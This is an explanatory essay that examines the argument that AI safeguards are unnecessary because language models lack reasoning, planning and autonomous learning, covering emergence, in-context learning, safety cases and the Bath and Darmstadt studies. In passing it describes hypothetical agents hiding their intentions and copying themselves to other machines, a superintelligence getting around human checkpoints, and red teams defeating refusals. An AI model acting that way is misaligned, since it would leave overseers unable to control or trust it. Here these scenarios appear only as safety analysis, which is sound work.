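# Whether AI safeguards are unnecessary if language models lack higher-level capabilities

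## What higher-level capabilities, emergence and safeguards are

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. As companies gave these models more to do, people increasingly disagreed about whether they need safeguards against catastrophic harm, on the scale of a biological attack or a crippled power grid. Some researchers, executives and officials argue that language models cannot reason, plan or gain new skills by themselves, so safeguards or laws against catastrophe are unneeded or premature. Others accept some or all of that premise but reject the conclusion.

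"Higher-level capabilities" here means general reasoning, long-range planning, autonomous learning and the pursuit of goals. Few people deny that models have the lower-level abilities to write fluently and recall facts. The boundary between lower and higher abilities is unsettled, so two people who both deny that models reason may be denying different things. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) borrows a scale from educational research that runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating, and draws the line between understanding and applying. A student who can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar ones has reached the understanding step. A linguist who works out the parts of speech of a language new to her has reached the applying step, because nobody gave her the classes in advance. *Large Language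 Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a different criterion, the ability to do more with less, as physicists did when they extended the inverse square law from gravity to electricity and sound.

### From predicting words to taking actions

Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with pretraining. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the usual account. Developers gather text from web pages, books and computer code, often trillions of tokens of it (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training can change, so that the model assigns a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. In symbols, training pushes up the sum

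L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token, the k tokens before it are its context, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label the data by hand. A model that does well on this objective nonetheless acquires grammar, relations between concepts and a good deal of factual knowledge.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it responds to an instruction without needing examples of the task. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In one version, people compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to approximate those preferences, then adjust the language model's parameters to favour answers that score well. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace human judgement because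 solutions are either correct or incorrect. Developers use this method to improve performance on problems that take many steps.

An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code. The harness assembles the prompt, passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser, adds the result to the prompt and repeats until the task is complete, with no person steering each step. It can also store notes, so an agent can look up what happened last week, whereas a bare model has only its parameters and the text in its prompt. When someone says that "language models" cannot plan or learn, it therefore matters whether they mean bare models or agents. Bonial and colleagues restrict their claims to text-only models and exclude agents,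 on the grounds that stored state, feedback and explicit computation can change what a system can do.

### Emergent abilities and in-context learning

The standard definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. As model size increases, performance stays near random guessing up to some point and then rises well above that level.

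Three-digit addition is a standard example of emergence. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives results for GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Anyone who had seen only the small versions' results would have predicted that larger versions would do no better.

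The definition depends on which models exist. Wei and colleagues point out that better data or training methods can later bring an ability to a smaller model, so the size at which the ability first appears is not fixed. Researchers also dispute how far the sudden jumps result from how they measure performance. Usage of the word varies too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), found that academic writing most often uses the 2022 definition, while the media tend to call anything emergent that a model picks up implicitly from predicting text. Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter usage, taken from the study of complex systems. Fluid dynamics describes water by its pressure and total mass and can ignore individual molecules. They would speak of emergence in a language model only with evidence that a comparably compact description has formed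 inside the network. By that standard, a sudden jump on a test is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

In-context learning is when a model does a task using examples in its prompt. Its parameters don't change, so the examples have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. Bonial and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which they gave to a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 that had only been pretrained. The model answered 12 instead of 11, because the result in both examples is one more than the true sum (a + b + 1).

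Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples per task and found that larger models gained more from them than smaller ones did. They intended "learning" to cover two possibilities, that the model acquires a task afresh when it reads the prompt or that it recognises a pattern already met in training. This ambiguity matters for emergence because researchers at Bath and Darmstadt attribute the reported emergent abilities to in-context learning. In Bonial and colleagues' view, instruction tuning lets a plain request serve the same purpose as examples do in a model without such tuning.

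Emergence became a safety concern around 2022 and 2023 because people don't prepare for abilities they haven't predicted. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Developers can plan investments around that trend, but performance on a single task can jump suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Their examples of jumps were harmless, but a harmful ability might appear in the same way, after being absent from every smaller model developers could have tested. It might also go unnoticed after release until someone typed the right prompt, as when players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss any subject. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent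 deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might emerge in future models. According to *Emergence* (2025), ChatGPT then came out with abilities that some people had thought were impossible or a decade away. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) says larger models might acquire dangerous capabilities "without warning". The concern had reached policy documents by 2024, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* described it as an open question whether anyone can predict new capabilities, and how far ahead.

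### Capability, mechanism and understanding

Arguments about emergence often confuse what a model can do, how it does it, and whether it understands what it is doing. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Researchers test what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that these scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may answer correctly because it memorized the test from its training data or picked up on a superficial cue in the wording. It may answer wrongly because the prompt format is awkward, much as a child can fail a test because she misunderstood the question. One failure therefore does not establish that the model lacks the ability.

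Mechanism concerns what happens inside a model. In one well-known experiment, which van Duijn and colleagues recount, researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could still read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they edited this internal representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Evidence this strong is scarce because it requires access to a model's parameters, which limits most such work to small models and narrow tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no such evidence for agents.

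Understanding is the most philosophical of these topics. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rule book to produce fluent Chinese answers. Searle argued that the person does not understand the Chinese, so handling symbols by rule is not enough for meaning. One reply is that the meaning of many concepts, such as "justice" or "prime number", lies largely in their relations to other concepts, and text is full of those relations. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

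Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a pocket calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic but which nobody calls intelligent. They suspect that language models may come to exceed human abilities in many areas in the same way. In the dispute over safeguards, someone who claims both that a model only matches patterns and that it cannot help anyone make a pathogen needs separate evidence for each claim, because the first is about the model's mechanism and the second is about what it can do.

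### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. This definition covers how people deploy and use a system as well as its technical properties, but it excludes intentional harm. The dispute over catastrophic risk includes intentional harm too, since much of it concerns criminals and terrorists.

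Some safeguards are built into the model. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to make a nerve agent, and then have testers, known as red teams, try to get past the refusals with cleverly worded prompts.

Other safeguards operate outside the model, so they don't depend on the model having learned to refuse. They matter most for agents. A company can run an agent on a computer with no internet connection, use separate software to monitor its actions and halt anything suspicious, or require human approval before it deletes files or sends money.

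A third kind of safeguard is what the developer of the model does as an organisation, and the main example is testing before release. Staff or outside experts check whether a new model gives real help with, say, breaking into computer networks, and managers delay the release if it does. Anwar and colleagues use the word "assurance" for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe, including tests of its behaviour, study of its inner workings and a developer's adherence to responsible practices.

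The fourth kind of safeguard is legal. A statute can require developers to admit independent auditors, or make developers liable for damage their systems cause. Liability lets each company choose its own precautions by comparing their cost with the cost of lawsuits.

Oversight means that people or institutions able to intervene check AI systems and their makers. It spans more than one of these categories. A clerk who must approve an agent's payments exercises oversight, and so does a regulator who can stop a release. Someone who calls safeguards unnecessary may mean all four kinds or only one. For example, an executive can oppose a liability law while her company trains its models to refuse some requests and tests them for months.

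### Capability sceptics and risk sceptics

A capability sceptic doubts that language models have or will gain higher-level capabilities. A risk sceptic doubts that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. A person can hold either doubt without the other, though commentators often treat the two as one camp. Bonial and colleagues doubt that text-only models have anything like advanced human reasoning, but they also expect a better account of how the models work to show where their use requires additional guardrails. Someone else might expect machines to reason better than people within a few years but consider catastrophe unlikely because they trust engineers to keep such machines under control. Doubt about capability supports doubt about risk only if catastrophe requires the capabilities that the models are said to lack.

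## The argument premise by premise

That "only if" is one step in a longer argument against safeguards. People tend to state parts of the argument and leave the rest implicit, so any complete version is a reconstruction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, worked the same way on three other arguments common in the press, writing out numbered premises without attributing the whole to any one critic. The strongest version of the argument against safeguards has four premises:

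1. A safeguard against a harm is warranted only if the system could bring that harm about.
2. The system could bring that harm about only if it had higher-level capabilities.
3. Language models lack higher-level capabilities.
4. They will not gain them before people could put the safeguard in place.

It follows that the safeguard is unwarranted.

Premise 1 is appealing because people don't usually guard against dangers that aren't present. Suppose a legislature is debating a law to stop a model from planning and carrying out an attack on a power grid without human direction. According to this argument, the law would bring no benefit, because no model can plan such an attack and legislators would have time to act if that changed. Safeguards can also make a model less useful. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for non-specialists, points out that a model with overly strict safeguards may refuse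 harmless requests.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Write W for "the safeguard is warranted", C for "the system could bring the harm about" and K for "the system has higher-level capabilities". Premises 1 and 2 form a chain:

W → C → K

Premises 3 and 4 together imply that K is false for the whole period from today until the safeguard could be working. W can be true only if K is true, so W is false too. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

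Premise 4 compares how fast safeguards can be put in place with how fast models improve. If a law takes three years to pass and models gain the dangerous ability in two, a legislature that starts today leaves a year without protection, and one that waits for the ability to appear leaves three. A company that can install a software filter in a week risks far less by waiting. Premise 4 may therefore be true of a filter and false of a law, even assuming the same rate of model improvement. It also depends on someone noticing the ability when it appears, because people who are waiting for it won't start work until they see it.

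### The short version denies the antecedent

A common short version of the argument is: "If models were capable, we would need safeguards. They are not capable, so we do not need safeguards." This is invalid because it has the form "if A, then B; not A; so not B", which logicians call denying the antecedent (the "if" part). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as a standard example of a formal fallacy, which a reader can spot from the argument's form alone. Capable models would be enough to justify safeguards, according to the first sentence, but other things might also justify them, such as criminals misusing a weak model or a bank relying on a model that makes mistakes.

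People easily make this mistake because they treat "if A, then B" as if it also meant "if B, then A". *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* (Godden and Zenker, 2015) quotes a passage in which Aristotle noticed this. Rain makes the ground wet, so people who see wet ground suppose that it has rained, although somebody may have spilled a bucket.

Philosophers disagree about how often to accuse a writer of this fallacy. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, discuss a textbook example with the same form as the short argument about safeguards: "If capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified. Since it doesn't, it isn't." As stated, this overlooks people who would justify the death penalty as retribution. Michael Burke argued in 1994 that a fair reader should supply the unstated premise that capital punishment is unjustified if it does not deter,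 which makes the argument valid. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald accept that reading of the textbook example but reject Burke's claim that published writers almost never commit the fallacy. They give Bertrand Russell as an example of a writer who did. Russell offered the wicked but believing Henry VIII as evidence against the view that people who don't believe in God behave badly. That view concerns only unbelievers, so a wicked believer is not a counterexample.

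The short argument about safeguards can be made valid in the same charitable way, by taking the speaker to mean that we would need safeguards *only if* models were capable. "Only if" introduces a necessary condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), I opened the locked door only if I used the key, so if I didn't use the key, I didn't open the door. Premise 1 of the full argument contains the "only if" that the short version lacks. But the speaker must then defend the claim that nothing except the missing capability could justify the safeguard. Whether a particular speaker holds that view depends on what else they have said. Someone who also wants protection against fraud by criminals using today's models doesn't hold it about safeguards in general.

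Even without the repair, the short version may have some force as evidence. Godden and Zenker consider an argument of this kind by another philosopher, Stone, who reasons that if A counts in favour of B, then the absence of A should count against B. They reply that how much it counts depends on facts that "if A, then B" leaves out. A little probability makes their point concrete. Suppose capable models would certainly make a safeguard warranted, and let q be the probability that it is warranted even if models lack the capability. Then

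P(W) = P(K) + (1 − P(K)) × q

and learning that models lack the capability lowers P(W) to q. With invented figures of 0.2 for P(K) and 0.7 for q, the probability that the safeguard is warranted falls only from 0.76 to 0.70. If q is 0.05 instead, it falls from 0.24 to 0.05. The disagreement is almost entirely about q, on which "if models were capable, we would need safeguards" has no bearing.

### From one safeguard to all safeguards

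Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that one safeguard is unnecessary against one harm. To support the broader conclusion that safeguards are unwarranted, premise 2 would have to hold for every harm that any safeguard addresses. That generalisation would be false if a simple system could cause even one of those harms.

A safeguard can also have several purposes. According to *Language Models*, developers use the same refusal training and output filters against bomb-making advice, hateful content and replies that encourage self-harm. Someone convinced that no model could help with a bomb would still have the other reasons to keep these safeguards.

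A University of Bath press release (2024) shows how quickly the generalisation can happen. It announced the Bath and Darmstadt study that attributed emergent abilities to in-context learning. The release said that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. It then reported the team's conclusion that developers can go on deploying them "without safety concerns, though the technology can still be misused". Misuse is a safety concern on any definition that includes criminals and terrorists, so the caveat largely contradicts the claim that there are no safety concerns.

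The researchers quoted in the release drew narrower policy conclusions, which do not amount to a case against safeguards in general. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath said it was premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats, but that existing misuse, such as fake news and fraud, needs attention. Iryna Gurevych, who led the team from Darmstadt, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

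### Words that change meaning between premises

A valid argument can still mislead if a key word changes meaning between premises. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that this happens in the standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. They said that one premise is about general intelligence, while another is about instrumental intelligence, roughly the skill of finding means to a given end. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Answering this kind of objection requires fixing one meaning and checking that every premise is still plausible. The argument against safeguards needs the same check because several of its terms can easily shift in meaning.

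The word "system" can mean different things in premises 1 and 3. Evidence for premise 3 often comes from tests of a bare model, whereas the harm in premise 1 would come from whatever a company deploys, which may be an agent with tools and stored notes. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) address this by having developers define the whole deployed system before making a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In their example, the system includes millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting access. They also warn that users can connect a model to extra software, called scaffolding, and that testers probably won't find the best scaffolding for every task. A bare model's failure on a test therefore doesn't establish premise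 3 for an agent built on that model.

"Could" is ambiguous in a way that can make the argument circular. A model may fail to give instructions for a nerve agent because it doesn't know them or because its developer trained it to refuse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) combines the two in its example of an "intrinsic" argument, which claims both that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it and that safety training makes it refuse. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to show that the system fails at relevant tasks even after developers have trained it specifically to succeed. They classify good behaviour from a system that could do harm under trustworthiness. The argument against safeguards needs their stricter definition of inability, because otherwise someone could see a model refuse, infer that it can't help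 and conclude that it never needed training to refuse.

Another problem is that premise 3 is about today's models, but a law may remain in force for decades. Clymer and colleagues tie every inability argument to a deployment window, a stated period of operation, and require separate evidence that the system will remain incapable throughout it, even if it learns or someone modifies it. To extend the window, a developer would need a new assessment, as operators do when they renew certificates in other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, but that later ones will not if capabilities keep growing.

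Some sceptics argue for premise 4 directly. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?*, a 2023 essay, argues that even a radically larger language model would still be a statistical predictor of words, and that "guessing the next word is just not sufficient to take over the world". The essay does address future models, but it assumes that this mechanism determines what any such system can do, and it leaves out what happens when software turns the predicted words into actions.

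Another defence of premise 4 is that dangerous systems may arrive but people will have chances to stop them. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons and lose the ability to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after construction would work, since a system that surpasses people at planning and persuasion could find ways around them. The argument is also awkward for opponents of safeguards, because checkpoints are useful only with oversight by someone who has the power to intervene.

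Writers also mean harms of different sizes. Swoboda and colleagues reserve "existential" for human extinction, but find that writers on both sides use it interchangeably with "catastrophic" and "extreme". Clymer and colleagues count billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as a catastrophe. Premise 2 is much easier to defend for extinction caused by a rogue machine, a scenario that typically assumes human-level or greater intelligence, than for thousands of deaths in an attack by people who used a model to obtain expert knowledge. Showing that no model could take over the world would not rule out such an attack.

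### What safeguards presuppose

Sceptics sometimes also object that safety measures presuppose dangerous emergent capabilities, so anyone who doubts those capabilities has no reason to want the measures. "Presuppose" can mean that a measure makes sense only if the dangerous capability already exists, only if it is likely to appear, or only if nobody can yet rule it out. Some safeguards don't depend on any of these conditions.

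*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives, as its example of a control argument, a developer's statement that a system is capable of serious harm but that restrictions prevent it from using that ability. The statement assumes that the capability exists, but a developer doesn't have to assume this to use the restrictions. A cautious company could install the same monitoring software around a model it was unsure about.

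Preparing for future capabilities comes closer to assuming that they are likely. A company that spends heavily this year to protect next year's model from theft, because it expects the model to be able to help attackers, is relying on a forecast. If the forecast is poor, the spending may be wasteful. A sceptic about emergence can fairly object to such a plan if the only evidence offered for it is past jumps in test scores.

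The only assumption behind testing for dangerous capabilities is that nobody can rule them out beforehand. Clymer and colleagues describe how such a test would support the claim that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team lists the ways users or the system itself could cause one if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier than the real plans, so that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the plans. Developers train the system on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and check that this training is good enough to bring out any ability the system has. If the system still fails, they must also argue that it will keep failing throughout the deployment window and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

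This procedure may well show that the capability is absent, which would support premise 3 for the system under test. A capability sceptic therefore has a particular reason to favour testing, which is itself a safeguard. It would be odd to treat a model's inability as established while calling the tests for it unnecessary.

Control tests often begin from an even stronger assumption. Clymer and colleagues have evaluators assume that some models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and then test whether the controls hold. The evaluators don't have to believe this, just as an engineer can calculate whether a bridge would survive an earthquake without predicting one.

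Premise 1 is too strict if "could bring that harm about" means that the system actually has the ability, because people reasonably guard against dangers they haven't been able to exclude. The premise is far more plausible if the phrase means that nobody can rule the ability out. But premises 2 to 4 then have to be secure enough to rule it out, and a lack of good evidence for the ability wouldn't do that.

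The following examples show how far the answer depends on the harm that a safeguard addresses.

| Safeguard | Harm to prevent | What the system must be able to do | Higher-level capability presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on weapons questions | A user makes a weapon with the model's help | Recall hazardous information and explain it clearly | None for known methods; for new designs, reasoning that nobody can rule out |
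| Human review of automated loan decisions | An applicant loses a loan through error or bias | Produce decisions that a bank acts on | None |
| Isolation of an agent with internet access | The agent damages or breaks into other people's computers | Take actions through its tools | None for accidents; for deliberate escape, planning and pursuit of goals that nobody can rule out |

For weapons questions, *Language Models* sets aside whether models are intelligent and attributes the danger to the information they contain and how easily they present it. This argument depends on models' recall and fluency, not on their ability to reason. One could still object that the information is already in libraries or that making a weapon takes laboratory skill. Reasoning becomes relevant if the worry is that a model will invent a weapon or work out why a user's attempt has failed.

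In loan review, a model's limited capabilities are a reason to have a safeguard, contrary to the objection. Anwar and colleagues note that a system can be trying to do what its developer intends and still fail because its capabilities are limited. A model that misreads an applicant's income needs checking for this reason. Better reasoning might reduce the need for a reviewer, but it wouldn't give the applicant anyone to appeal to. This safeguard meets the condition in premise 1 because the system can cause the harm, but premise 2 is false of it.

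An agent with access to a customer's server can delete files there by misunderstanding an instruction. It would need much more capability to hide its intentions and copy itself to another machine. Keeping the agent on a locked-down computer guards against both, so somebody who finds the second scenario absurd may still have sufficient reason to isolate it because of the first.

### Why safeguards do not prove that models are powerful

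Capability sceptics sometimes hear the reverse argument, that the models must be powerful because companies build safeguards for them. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, describes how this kind of reasoning helps to sell AI. A customer may think that a product that could wipe out civilisation can surely deal with office email. Serazio does not endorse the pitch, and he accepts that a warning can be both sincere and a form of advertising.

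"If models are not powerful, companies do not need safeguards" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if companies need safeguards, models are powerful". But observing that companies build safeguards does not show that they need them. They may build them out of caution, to satisfy a regulator or for publicity. The conditional is also false for many safeguards, since a company may need one because its model is unreliable, as with loans.

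Starting instead from "if models were powerful, companies would build safeguards" doesn't help, because inferring power from the safeguards would then affirm the consequent, as in Aristotle's example of the wet ground. TechTalks accuses believers in machine reasoning of the same error when they argue that a computer that reasons would describe a solution, this one describes a solution, and so it reasons. The sales pitch and the short argument against safeguards both depend on the unstated assumption that only powerful models call for safeguards. The salesman uses it to infer that a model with safeguards is powerful, and the sceptic uses it to infer that safeguards are pointless for a model that lacks power.

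A safeguard could still be evidence that a model is powerful, depending on how well companies judge when they need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lambert, who doesn't always take an active part in seminars but has a knack for picking good ones. His presence is a reason to think a seminar is good, although it isn't what makes the seminar good. AI companies may not have the same knack. According to The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous, but when the company later released it, nothing happened beyond greater curiosity about OpenAI's work.

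Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model in 2026 has better support. The Straits Times reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, which would be evidence of ability even if Anthropic had not limited access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* adds that OpenAI soon restricted access to a security tool of its own.

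Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the warnings are not a commercial trick. He notes that in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it is weak evidence of what current models can do, since a fear held in 2013 can't have been based on products released years later. And even if a warning helps to sell a product, that doesn't show the product is harmless.

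To be consistent, anyone who thinks a particular safeguard is warranted but denies that models have, or may soon have, higher-level capabilities must reject premise 1 or premise 2.

### Which premise each position denies

The Bath and Darmstadt researchers provide evidence for premises 3 and 4, though they allow for measures against misuse. Executives and officials who want to delay rules can accept that powerful systems will come. They rely mainly on premise 4 and conclude that rules are not needed yet.

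People who want safeguards on limited systems deny premise 2, at least for the harms that concern them. Many of them accept premise 3, as do critics of AI hype who want stricter oversight of products already in use. People who expect the missing abilities to appear soon or without warning deny premise 4. Supporters of matching safeguards to tested capability do not accept premises 3 and 4 for language models in general and want evidence about each system. Some of them also reject premise 1 if it requires a proven ability, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a precaution.

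## The research case that language models cannot gain dangerous abilities

Language researchers Harish Tayyar Madabushi at Bath, Iryna Gurevych at Darmstadt and their colleagues have made the best-developed scientific case for premises 3 and 4. Their 2024 study attributed emergent abilities to in-context learning, and they have since extended the argument in several papers. If this argument is right, language models have not gained general reasoning as they have grown, and they will not gain it by growing further.

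### How in-context learning could explain emergent abilities

A base model, which has had pretraining but no instruction tuning, does little better than guessing when asked how someone will feel after a friend's remark. If the prompt first gives a few such questions with their answers, a large enough base model does much better. An instruction-tuned model can do well with no examples. The group suspected that instruction tuning teaches a model to treat a plain request the way a base model treats a set of examples. If so, the same mechanism produces both answers, and the tuned model hasn't gained the ability to reason about people that it appears to have.

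To test this, they compared the tasks that base models could solve when given examples with those that instruction-tuned models could solve without examples. Bonial and colleagues put the number of experiments at 1,000, though the University of Bath press release mentions "thousands". The two sets of tasks overlapped heavily. This is real evidence, because in-context learning could not have been the whole explanation if instruction-tuned models had solved many tasks that base models could not solve even with examples.

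The group also attributes sudden jumps in scores to in-context learning, which becomes more powerful as models grow and at some size is strong enough for a given task. This explanation is separate from the argument that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. The group argues that in-context learning, a large memory and skill with language are enough to explain both what models get right and what they get wrong. A model that follows an instruction without reasoning about it can write a fluent answer that fits the request but is false.

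In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a policy post from February 2025, Tayyar Madabushi argues that language models do not act on their own because they need explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks. He compares them to a person who completes a task by following examples, who also needs somebody to explain the task first. Bonial and colleagues similarly argue that in-context learning can never give a model agency, because the user's examples always limit what the model does.

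This step is weaker than the ones before it. An instruction can specify a goal and leave the means to the model, as when someone types "get this program to run" without deciding which files to change. In an agent, much of the prompt may come from tools or the model's own earlier output rather than from a person. So a model that needs a prompt can still do things that nobody spelled out. In cases of misuse, the user who wants to do harm supplies the instructions.

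### Ninety instruction-tuned models

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (January 2025), Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych compared base and instruction-tuned models under tighter control. They did the instruction tuning themselves, so they knew which tasks each model had been tuned on. They tuned 90 models, starting from Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The tuning data came from 37 tasks, including translation, summarising and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

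An instruction-tuned model is trained on thousands of examples, while a base model sees only a handful in its prompt, so the two were unlikely to score equally. Bigoulaeva and colleagues instead tested whether they tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. They ran each base model with no examples as a control, then with genuine examples, and compared it with an ordinary instruction-tuned version. They also tuned a version to write two examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. If the base model improved, that was evidence that the tuned version had identified the kind of task.

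The tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 tended to score higher on tests where the base model also scored higher, and the rank correlation was statistically significant. Results were similar for the smaller Llama 2 and the Mistral model. Some of the larger Llama 2's scores follow, in per cent and averaged over three rounds of training. The first five tests cover types of task that the tuning left out.

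| Test | Chance | Base model, no examples | Base model with examples | Instruction-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 19 | 29 | 27 |
| Strange Stories (understanding characters) | 50 | 38 | 53 | 50 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Judging causes | 50 | 47 | 50 | 46 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 50 | 52 | 51 | 62 |
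| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 |

On the first five tests, the tuned model does well only where the base model also does well when given examples. Both are far above chance on social situations and slightly above it on logical deduction, and neither can keep track of seven shuffled objects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not create fundamentally new capabilities.

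The last two rows complicate this. The tuned model had been trained on the task in the final row, so its score of 81 per cent is expected. For the task in the row above, it had been trained only on related tasks, yet it scored 62 per cent, while the base model with examples scored at chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that a tuned model is limited by its pretraining data "with the added influence of the instruction-tuning dataset". This is a large concession in an argument about safety, because developers choose what goes into that dataset.

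The researchers also tried to break the correlation by making the prompts more complicated, translating them into Scottish Gaelic, and replacing helpful labels such as "Premise" with neutral ones such as "Input 1". Both kinds of model did poorly in Gaelic and got worse without the helpful labels, as one would expect if both rely on patterns from pretraining. The researchers could not rule out that some of the test questions were in the pretraining data, which neither Meta nor Mistral has published.

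A correlation between scores is not enough to show a shared mechanism. Two students who use different methods will have correlated marks if some exam questions are harder than others. The correlation is even weaker evidence that pretraining data sets a limit, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues never varied that data. They rely on earlier research into base models for that claim.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to this kind of inference and list the January 2025 study among the work their criticism applies to. A base model's training rewards likely text, and a wrong answer is sometimes the likeliest text. A good textbook, for example, may follow a question with a common mistake in order to explain it. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and another 7,600 in which the second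 sentence was "Sam made dinner." Most of the models usually completed both by naming the other person and repeating what that person did. This gives a valid conclusion in the first case and commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent in the second. Chan and colleagues argue that neither output is evidence of good or bad reasoning, since nobody had trained the models to give correct answers. A base model's failures are therefore a poor guide to what it could do after such training.

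The objection has less force here than against studies of base models alone, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested tuned models directly and gave the base models examples to show what was wanted. Chan and colleagues doubt that examples reliably solve the problem, because a model may copy only their format, but they accept that scores before and after tuning often correlate. Their criticism does count against the January 2025 paper's suggestion that researchers can learn what tuned models can achieve by studying the simpler base models. The tuning in that study was also light, with one pass through 20,000 examples that took about eight hours on a single graphics processor for an ordinary tuned model. The study can show that this much training did not take a model beyond what the base model could do with examples, but it cannot show that much longer training of a different kind would have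 the same result.

### Context-directed extrapolation

In a 2025 position paper, revised in October 2026, Bonial and colleagues develop the findings into a general account they call context-directed extrapolation. On this account, a model extends patterns from its training data to new cases, and the prompt determines which patterns it extends. If the task closely resembles the training data, the model can rely on memory and seems to be parroting. If the prompt points to suitable patterns, the model can handle new cases and seems to be reasoning. If the prompt points to the wrong patterns, or no suitable ones exist, the model hallucinates, giving a fluent but false answer.

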